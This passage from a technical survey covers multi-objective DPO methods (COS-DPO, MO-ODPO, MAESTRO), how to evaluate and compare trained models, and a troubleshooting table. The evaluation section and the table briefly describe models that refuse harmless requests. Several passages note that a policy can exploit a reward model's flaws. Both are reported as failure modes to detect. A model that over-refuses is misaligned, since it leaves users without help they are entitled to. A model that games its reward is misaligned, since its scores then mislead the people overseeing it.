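Ren and colleagues' method, COS-DPO, applies this idea to per-objective losses. At each training step, it draws a new set of weights $w$ from a Dirichlet distribution, gives the weights to the policy, and minimises the correspondingly weighted sum of losses:

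$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\Big[\sum_k w_k\,\mathcal{L}_k\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,w)\big)\Big].$$

The Dirichlet distribution produces non-negative weights that sum to one. With $\alpha = 1$ for every objective, all sets of weights are equally likely. Smaller values favour extreme weights, and larger values favour balanced weights. λ-DPO also drew random weights but did not give them to the policy.

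The weights enter the language model through eight *virtual tokens*, which are trainable vectors placed before the prompt. A small network turns the weights into a grid of multipliers that rescale these vectors. Changing the weights therefore changes the model's input and leaves the rest of the model the same.

COS-DPO also lets the developer adjust $\beta$ after training. The DPO loss depends on $\beta$ times the log-ratio, so doubling $\beta$ and halving the log-ratio leaves the loss unchanged. To get the policy for $c\beta$, the developer combines the two models' log-probabilities, weighting the trained policy by $1/c$ and the reference model by $1 - 1/c$. Ren and colleagues tested this on search-ranking models. For a language model, mixing the next-token scores would only approximate the result for whole responses, and the developer would have to run both models.

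#### Results and cost

Ren and colleagues compared the methods on PKU-SafeRLHF, using 11 sets of weights and eight A100 GPUs. They measured each front by its *hypervolume*, the area between the front and a fixed bad point. A larger hypervolume is better, and the fixed point here is a loss of 1.1 on both objectives.

| Method | GPT-2 hypervolume | GPT-2 training time | Alpaca-7B hypervolume | Alpaca-7B training time |
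|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate weighted-loss runs | 0.1767 | 4.2 hours | 0.1687 | 26.2 hours |
| DPO soups | 0.1840 | 0.8 hours | 0.1427 | 4.8 hours |
| COS-DPO | 0.1942 | 0.4 hours | 0.1689 | 2.4 hours |

COS-DPO took about as long as a single ordinary run and matched or beat the separate runs. But the results on Alpaca-7B are weak evidence of how well it covers trade-offs. An untrained policy has a loss of 0.693 on each objective, which gives a hypervolume of $(1.1 - 0.693)^2 \approx 0.166$. The best Alpaca front has a hypervolume only about 2% larger, and the front from DPO soups has a smaller hypervolume than the untrained policy. The hypervolume also measures losses on preference pairs rather than the quality of generated answers.

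The method did better on the web-search ranking task with five objectives. Its hypervolume was 24% larger than that of separate weighted-loss runs, and training took just over a quarter of the time. These were small ranking models, so the result may not carry over to language models.

Small values of $\alpha$ widened the front on both the ranking task and PKU-SafeRLHF. They left the model slightly undertrained overall on the ranking task, but did not necessarily reduce the hypervolume on PKU-SafeRLHF.

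### MO-ODPO: generating pairs during training

Gupta and colleagues' method, MO-ODPO (multi-objective online DPO), puts the weights into the prompt as text. It needs a reward model for each objective but no existing preference pairs. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw weights from a Dirichlet distribution and round them to one decimal place.
2. Add them to the prompt, for example "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2".
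3. Generate two responses with the current policy.
4. Score both with the reward models and take the weighted average of each response's scores.
5. Mark the response with the higher average as preferred and apply the ordinary DPO loss.

Suppose the first response scores 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness, and the second scores 0.5 and 0.7. With a helpfulness weight of 0.8, the weighted averages are 0.70 and 0.54, so the first response wins. With a weight of 0.2, they are 0.40 and 0.66, so the second wins. The label changes at a weight of about 0.57. If one response scored higher on both objectives, it would win at every weight, and the policy could not learn from that pair how to use the weights. The method therefore needs pairs in which each response scores higher on a different objective.

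#### Results

Gupta and colleagues tested MO-ODPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and on Reddit summaries, using two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model. They trained MO-ODPO for two passes over the prompts and each specialist model used for merging for one pass, so the total training was the same with two objectives. MO-ODPO's Pareto front dominated those of rewarded soups, prompt-conditioned reinforcement learning and the supervised method Rewards-in-Context. Merging specialists trained with online DPO gave a wider front with the highest scores on single objectives, but worse trade-offs in between.

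A separate language model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, also compared the answers. A method won on a prompt only if its answer was better on one quality and no worse on the other. MO-ODPO's win rates were 3–15% higher than those of the other methods, with the smallest lead over prompt-conditioned reinforcement learning.

The best distribution of weights varied between tasks. On the helpfulness and harmlessness data, a small $\alpha$ produced a policy that was either helpful or harmless but could not balance the two. On the summarisation data, a large $\alpha$ made the policy give similar responses at every weight.

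*Which Preferences to Train On?* reports a failed attempt to reproduce the method with LLaMA-2-7B and LoRA. The front stayed collapsed after four passes, despite trials of several learning rates and values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The paper suggests that the starting model must already be able to vary its responses along both objectives. If both responses to a prompt are nearly the same, changing the weights rarely changes which one is preferred. A developer can check this before training by generating pairs and counting how often the label changes with the weights.

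### MAESTRO: training hardest where the model does worst

The same paper introduces MAESTRO, which adjusts the distribution of weights during training. It also puts the weights into the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", along with a description of each objective. It trains with PPO on the weighted rewards instead of using a DPO loss.

MAESTRO pits the policy against an adversary that controls the Dirichlet parameters:

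$$\max_\theta\ \min_\alpha\ \mathbb{E}_{w\sim\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\big[J_w(\pi_\theta)\big].$$

Here $J_w$ is the policy's average weighted reward when its prompt contains the weights $w$. In each round, the policy first answers eight prompts with weights from the current distribution. The adversary scores each answer according to how it compares with the others in the batch on each objective, so that a reward with large numbers does not dominate. It then updates each parameter by

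$$\alpha_i \leftarrow \alpha_i\, e^{-\eta g_i},$$

where $g_i$ estimates how much the average score would rise if $\alpha_i$ increased, and $\eta$ is the adversary's learning rate. This makes low-scoring weights more likely. The policy then trains on 64 prompts with weights from the new distribution.

The table shows results for LLaMA-2-7B on BeaverTails, with harmlessness and helpfulness as the objectives. Hypervolume is measured in rewards, so it is not comparable with Ren and colleagues' figures. The last column gives each method's weighted reward at the objective weights where it did worst. Bone Soups merges models trained on mixtures of rewards, and Panacea builds the objective weights into the model's LoRA layers.

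| Method | GPU hours | Hypervolume | Lowest weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven separate PPO runs | 101.9 | – | – |
| Rewarded soups | 18.5 | 8.79 | 0.29 |
| Bone Soups | at least 18.8 | 9.48 | 0.41 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.1 | 6.60 | 0.02 |
| Panacea | 20.4 | 7.72 | 0.32 |
| MAESTRO | 9.0 | 10.59 | 0.76 |

MAESTRO also matched or exceeded the separate runs in the plotted fronts, using less than a tenth of their compute. It still outperformed the other methods when reward models not used in training scored the answers. On summaries, its hypervolume (1.478) was practically the same as that of Bone Soups (1.470), which had the better worst-case score.

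The adversary accounts for only part of this success. In tests on HH-RLHF with three fixed values of $\alpha$, the best fixed value came fairly close to MAESTRO for harmlessness and helpfulness, but MAESTRO's advantage was much larger for humour and helpfulness. The best value for the first pair was the worst for the second, so the adversary may be useful mainly because the developer does not have to search for a suitable value.

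A policy can score low for some weights even when it has no room to improve. Suppose the best attainable score is 0.5 with balanced weights and 0.9 with extreme ones. The adversary will keep favouring balanced weights even after the policy has reached 0.5 with them. GroupDRO has a similar weakness when one objective has noisy labels. The same problem could arise if a developer added an adversary to COS-DPO and used the DPO losses as its scores.

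#### When the front collapses to a point

*Which Preferences to Train On?* also tested two objectives that barely conflict, a summary's faithfulness and its score from a general-purpose reward model. The two reward models ranked 43.8% of response pairs the same way, much closer to chance than the 26.1% for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails.

MAESTRO's front collapsed to a single point, and the model gave nearly identical responses whatever the weights. The results of separate PPO runs were only slightly spread out, so the lack of variety came mainly from the objectives rather than from using one model. When two objectives are nearly unrelated, a policy can often find responses that score well on both, so changing the weights makes little difference.

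Agreement between reward models does not fully predict this collapse. Another pair, faithfulness and a reward model trained on human judgements of summaries, had almost the same agreement, 43.6%, but produced a short front. Training models at the two extreme weights is the more direct test.

### Choosing a method

None of these studies compares COS-DPO, MO-ODPO and MAESTRO under the same conditions, so the choice among them depends mostly on whether the developer has preference pairs or reward models.

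| Trade-offs needed | Training budget | Fidelity needed | Suggested method |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, because the objectives mostly agree | One run | Any | A single model with fixed weights |
| A few, with known weights | One run for each | High | Direct training, repeated if results vary between runs |
| A few, with weights still undecided | Several runs | High | PALM, then compare the models it selects |
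| A few more between existing models | No new runs | Moderate | Merge the two nearest models and test the result |
| Many, with two or three objectives | One run per objective | Moderate | Rewarded soups or DPO soups |
| Many, with preference pairs for each objective | About one run | Moderate | COS-DPO, with extra checks on generated answers |
| Many, with a reward model for each objective | One or two passes over the prompts | Moderate to high | MAESTRO, or MO-ODPO if the starting model already gives varied responses |

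## Judging whether the training worked

A developer can check a trained model in stages, starting with losses that take minutes to compute and ending with repeated training runs. A good result at one stage may be followed by a bad one at the next.

### Losses and margins on held-out pairs

Before training, the developer sets aside some preference pairs for each objective. Splitting the data by prompt is safest. UltraFeedback has up to six pairs per prompt, so a random split would put responses from the training set into the test set. Three numbers are worth recording for each objective: the average loss, the share of pairs with a positive margin, and the average log-probability of the preferred responses.

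An objective's loss is hard to interpret without two reference points, the starting value of 0.693 and the held-out loss of a model trained on that objective alone. A final loss of 0.60 is 19% of the way from the first to the second if the single-objective model reaches 0.20, but 70% of the way if noisy labels keep that model at 0.56.

A higher margin does not always mean better text, because the margin compares two stored responses that the model will almost never write. In the first DPO example, the preferred response had a log-probability of −40 after training, so the policy would produce it about once in $2 \times 10^{17}$ attempts. Users see other responses, which the loss affects only indirectly. The margin can also rise while the preferred response becomes less likely, an effect called likelihood displacement.

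An average margin can also hide uneven progress. A rise from 0.5 to 1.0 could mean that every pair gained 0.5, or that one pair in ten gained 5 and the rest gained nothing. The share of pairs with a positive margin helps tell these cases apart.

The measure that Chen and colleagues used for summaries does not subtract the reference model's log-probabilities, so it favours shorter summaries, which usually have higher total log-probabilities. If one summary is ten tokens longer than the other, the difference in log-probability can easily reach 10, and the logistic function turns that into a score close to 0 or 1. The measure is then little more than a count of the pairs that the policy ranks correctly.

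### Scoring generated answers

The next step is to generate answers to new prompts and score them on each objective. The prompts should include harmful requests, ordinary questions, and harmless questions that sound dangerous. Without the last group, a model that refuses too much can look safe without scoring lower on the other objectives.

**Reward models** are fast and give the same answer the same score every time. But a policy trained against a reward model can learn that model's flaws, so the final scores should come from a different reward model. Length and repetition can also distort the scores, as Tsoi and Dönmez found on UltraFeedback.

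Some scorers measure the wrong thing. In a test on PKU-SafeRLHF, Lu and Jiang scored harmlessness with a classifier that detects toxic language, so dangerous instructions would probably pass if they were worded politely. The model scored 0.999 before any training, which left almost no room to measure an improvement.

Their other experiments show why every objective needs its own score. A model trained only for conciseness got a perfect conciseness score of 1.000 with answers about two tokens long, but solved none of the mathematics problems. In a summarisation test with several objectives, summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, and faithfulness rose, but coverage of the reference summary fell from 0.241 to 0.054. Before relying on a scorer, a developer can test it on answers of known quality, such as a blank answer, a bare refusal, and a good answer padded with repetition.

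**AI judges** can follow written criteria and compare two answers directly. They may favour the longer answer. They may also favour the one they see first, so the developer should present each pair in both orders. The judge's instructions also affect how it weighs the objectives against each other. GPT-5.1 put harmlessness first when it judged RACO, so its verdicts are a poor guide for a developer who mainly wants helpfulness.

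Ties can change which objective appears to have improved more. With Gemma, the MGDA-Decoupled model had a net win rate of 6.6 on instruction following and 5.6 on honesty. However, 47% of the honesty comparisons were ties, which Vári-Kakas and colleagues attribute partly to creative prompts that contain no facts to check. The order reverses when ties are left out, because the model won 55% of the remaining comparisons on honesty and 53% on instruction following.

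People can say whether an answer helped them, but they are slow and expensive, and they may reward confident mistakes that they have no time to check. They also disagree more on some qualities than on others. A practical compromise is to have several people rate a few hundred answers and measure how often the automatic judge agrees with them. This is measured separately for each objective because a judge that is reliable on helpfulness may not be reliable on honesty.

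### Comparing whole fronts

When each method produces several models, the clearest result is that one method's front dominates the other's, meaning that every model on the second front is dominated by some model on the first. Fronts often cross, though, and researchers then usually summarise each one with a single number.

#### Hypervolume

With two objectives, the hypervolume is the area between the front and the bad point. In the earlier example, the helpfulness and harmlessness scores are (0.80, 0.40) for model P, (0.65, 0.65) for Q and (0.40, 0.85) for R. If the bad point is (0, 0), the area divides into three vertical strips, each as high as the best harmlessness score available at that level of helpfulness.

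| Helpfulness range | Width | Height | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.85 (R) | 0.3400 |
| 0.40 to 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.65 (Q) | 0.1625 |
| 0.65 to 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.40 (P) | 0.0600 |
| Total | | | 0.5625 |

Suppose another method produces one model with scores of (0.70, 0.70). Its hypervolume is 0.49, which is lower than the three-model front's. If the bad point is (0.3, 0.3) instead, the single model's hypervolume is 0.16 and the three-model front's is 0.1575, so the single model ranks higher. The developer should therefore choose the bad point before seeing the results, and check whether another reasonable choice would change the ranking.

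Adding a model can never reduce the hypervolume, so a method with 11 models has an advantage over one with five. The method with 11 also has more chances for a model to score well by luck. Choosing the non-dominated models on one set of prompts and scoring them on another removes much of this luck.

#### Other summaries

The *worst-objective score* is a model's lowest score on any objective. It is 0.65 for Q and 0.40 for both P and R. This measure suits a developer who wants no objective neglected, but the objectives must be scored on comparable scales. If one reward model gives scores between 0 and 1 and another between −10 and 10, the minimum mostly reflects the choice of scale.

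A weighted average has a different problem, because the ranking of methods can depend on the weights. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* compared several methods on translation from English into French and Chinese. MGDA did better than PCGrad and GradNorm (another method that adjusts the weights during training) when French counted for 90% of the average, but worse when the languages counted equally. The ranking changed because the methods had reached different points on the same Pareto front.

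Comparisons should also include the distance from the reference model, because a policy can often gain reward by moving further away. To estimate the KL divergence, the developer samples answers from the policy and averages the log of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's. An answer with a log-probability of −40 under the policy and −46 under the reference model contributes 6. Using stored responses instead would give a different quantity. If one method scores higher only at a larger distance, a smaller $\beta$ might give the other method the same gain.

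### Random variation and unequal tuning

Scores vary with the test prompts and with the training run. A developer can estimate the variation from test prompts with a paired bootstrap, by drawing prompts at random with replacement, recomputing the difference between two models' scores on those prompts, and repeating this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the differences gives a 95% confidence interval.

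Detecting a small difference between two models takes many prompts. For example, MGDA-Decoupled's overall lead over equal weights on Gemma is 1.2 points in net win rate. Detecting a difference of that size would take about 27,000 prompts, assuming that ties are rare and that the two models' results on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5.

Measuring how much the model would change if the developer trained it again requires several runs with different random seeds. A bootstrap over prompts does not measure this. Tsoi and Dönmez, for example, report bootstrap intervals but trained each model only once.

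Repeating a run with different seeds can still understate how uncertain a result is. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* simulated a common way of tuning, in which researchers try three learning rates, each ten times the last, and keep the best result. Shifting all three rates up or down together changed the best result six to seven times as much as changing the seed did, measured by standard deviation. A new method can therefore appear better because the learning rates tried happened to suit it.

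The same paper collected published results on a benchmark with 40 facial attributes. Reported error ranged from 8.25% to 10.82% for MGDA and from 8.71% to 9.99% for a plain sum of losses, so differences between papers were larger than most differences between methods. Kurin and colleagues noticed that several papers reported scores on the validation data, which makes it easier to overfit to those data.

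A fair comparison gives each method the same number of training runs for tuning. If one method has an extra setting, such as RACO's radius, the runs used to tune it should count towards that method's total. The same number of runs could go towards tuning the weighted sum's learning rate or weights.

### Do conflict-handling methods beat a tuned weighted sum?

Many of the field's claims depend on this question, and the published advantages on DPO losses are small. MGDA-Decoupled scored about one point higher overall than equal weights on two models, and RACO won 56.8% of its comparisons with a weighted sum. Vári-Kakas and colleagues did not tune the weights in their baseline.

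#### The sceptical results

Kurin and colleagues tested specialised methods on overlapping digits, facial attributes, street scenes and robot control, and none consistently beat a plain sum of the losses with standard regularisation. They also took longer. With 40 facial attributes, PCGrad took about 35 times as long as the plain sum because it computed a full gradient for every task. Methods that used gradients of a smaller shared representation took between 1.05 and 2.4 times as long. On 50 robot tasks, a run took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad, MGDA or one other method.

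Kurin and colleagues suggest that the specialised methods act as regularisers. Without explicit regularisation, training on the plain sum of the losses began to overfit earlier, but stopping it sooner gave comparable results. MGDA can also stop at points where the sum could still fall. If this explanation is right, the methods may help less in DPO, where a single pass over the data leaves less time to overfit. Kurin and colleagues call the explanation partial and do not rule out settings where the plain sum does worse.

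*Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* tuned the weights as well. For each pair of translation tasks, the researchers trained 54 models, one for each combination of nine weights and six learning rates. They used a small network so that the tasks would compete for capacity. When French was paired with Chinese or German, the results of every specialised method fell on the front that the fixed weights had already traced. In most runs, the weights these methods computed barely changed during training.

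Romanian had far less training data than French, and some fixed weights close to 0.3 and 0.7 gave the best test results on both languages. The specialised methods settled on nearly equal weights and generalised worse.

Computing separate gradients also slowed training from 11.5 to 4.8 steps per second, a larger drop than expected from the number of operations. A network with four times as many layers, trained with fixed objective weights, still ran at 5.5 steps per second and had a better Pareto front. For these tasks, a larger model was a better use of the extra computation.

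The two papers differ on whether equal weights are enough. On street scenes, one loss was about ten times as large as the other, and most of the best models in the second paper were trained with a weight below 0.2 on the larger loss. Equal weights are a more reasonable first guess for DPO because its losses all start at 0.693, but label noise and conflicts can still make them a poor choice.

#### The reply

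Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, proved that training with fixed task weights can miss balanced solutions. They studied linear networks in which several tasks share a layer that is too narrow to fit them all well. In one experiment, they used networks with a single shared unit to predict three measurements from robot arms. They trained 100,000 models with random task weights, and most did well on only one or two tasks. MGDA and a faster version of it reached balanced solutions that none of those models had reached.

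This result shows that tuning the weights is not always enough, but it does not transfer directly to DPO. For a single shared unit, fixed weights can reach the whole front if flipping the signs of some tasks' ideal predictions leaves no two of them negatively correlated. With two tasks, one flip is always enough, so the problem arises only with three or more. Each task in Hu and colleagues' networks also had its own output layer, whereas DPO objectives usually share one implicit reward. A wide enough shared layer removes the conflict completely in those networks, but a language model of any size still has to choose between two responses that the objectives rank in opposite orders.

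Hu and colleagues argue that the theory used to explain the earlier experiments assumes convex losses, so the success of fixed weights in real networks still needs an explanation. They do not dispute the experiments themselves.

#### Tests on language models

The closest test on language models is the reinforcement learning comparison by Lu and Jiang. In 19 of their 30 runs on mathematics problems, accuracy fell well below its peak while another objective improved, and 18 of those 19 runs were on two Qwen2.5 models. To check that the other objectives were responsible, they trained one of these models for accuracy alone. It finished at 53.5% accuracy, compared with 35.9% when trained on all three objectives with equal weights.

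No method was best throughout. On the Qwen2.5 base model, accuracy fell from its peak by 14 percentage points with the weighted sum and by 42 with MGDA. On Qwen3-1.7B, only the weighted sum had this problem. It disappeared when Lu and Jiang switched to another reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, so the training algorithm mattered as much there as the way of combining objectives.

The weighted sum in these runs used equal, untuned weights. Lu and Jiang's method, COVER, raises an objective's weight when higher rewards on that objective are only weakly linked to the training signal. In its best setting on the Qwen2.5 base model, COVER raised the weight on accuracy to 74% of the total. Final accuracy rose from 35.8% to 43.5%, while conciseness fell somewhat. A fixed weight of similar size might have had the same effect. On an instruction-following test, COVER scored within 0.03 of equal weights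 on every objective.

#### What a sweep costs

Conflict handling could still be worthwhile if it replaced a compute-intensive search for weights. With DPO, the compute needed for that search depends mainly on the number of objectives. Ren and colleagues' 11 weighted-sum runs on Alpaca-7B took about 19 GPU hours each. At that rate, with three learning rates for every set of weights, the total GPU hours would be as follows.

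| Search | Sets of weights | Runs | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two objectives, five weights | 5 | 15 | 285 |
| Four objectives, steps of 0.2 | 56 | 168 | about 3,200 |

MGDA-Decoupled avoids a sweep over weights because it needs no weights, but the developer has to accept the trade-off it produces. RACO still takes the weights as an input, and it adds a radius to tune. The case for MGDA-Decoupled is strongest when there are four or more objectives and the developer has no firm view about their importance. With two objectives, many developers can run a sweep and see the trade-offs before choosing one.

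None of these results shows that conflict handling reliably beats a tuned weighted sum on DPO losses. They do not rule this out either, because the most thorough sweeps were done on translation and image tasks. A decisive experiment would train both kinds of method on the same conflicting pairs, with the same number of tuning runs and at least three seeds, and compare the generated answers at equal distance from the reference model.

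### The scale of the evidence

Most of the experiments on language models used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, two to five objectives, and automatic judges. AMoPO's tests on models with 14 and 32 billion parameters are exceptions in size. Interference between different prompts might weaken in a larger model that can distinguish them better, but experiments on small models cannot show whether it does.

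Separate gradients are also harder to handle in large models. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution (2026)* explains that developers split such a model's gradients across many GPUs. Methods that compare full gradients must wait until every objective's gradient is complete, so each GPU has to keep its whole local gradient until the backward pass ends. The paper's method resolves conflicts in one small block of parameters at a time, so the extra memory does not grow with the number of objectives.

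It is unclear how widely large developers use a separate loss for each objective. Lu and Jiang say that combining objectives with weights is common, and cite Kimi k1.5, a large model trained with reinforcement learning, as an example of fixed weights. *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective* (2026) also calls a weighted sum of gradients common. It describes a system that learns from users' likes, dislikes and clicks, and keeps the rewards for different objectives separate when computing updates. Both examples use rewards, so neither is evidence that large developers train with a separate DPO loss for each objective.

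### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom | Likely causes | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| One objective's loss keeps rising | Its weight is too low, or the gradients conflict | Train for longer, raise the weight, then try CAGrad-Clip |
| Margins grow while preferred responses become less likely | Likelihood displacement | Remove pairs with very similar responses, or use a loss such as Cal-DPO or Gate-DPO |
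| Held-out margins improve but answers do not | The stored responses differ from what the policy writes | Generate and label new pairs with the current policy |
| Answers become long or repetitive | Length bias in the labels or reward model, or poor decoding settings | Generate again with repetition controls and compare answers of similar length |
| Different weights give nearly the same model | The objectives agree, or most of the change happens near equal weights | Measure the conflict rate, then try weights closer to one half or a larger beta |
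| The model refuses harmless requests | Too few harmless prompts, or a strict safety constraint | Add harmless prompts that sound dangerous and limit refusals on them |
| A constraint's multiplier keeps growing | The ceiling is below the lowest attainable loss | Train on that objective alone to find its minimum, then raise the ceiling |
| Adaptive weights stay on one objective | Its labels are noisy, so its loss stays high | Subtract the lowest attainable loss, or return to fixed weights |
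| MODPO becomes unstable | The primary objective's weight is close to zero | Make the objective with the larger weight the primary one |
| Scores rise on one reward model only | The policy has learned that model's flaws | Score with other judges, then increase beta or stop earlier |
| The best method changes between runs | The difference is smaller than the random variation | Add seeds and prompts, and try more learning rates for every method |
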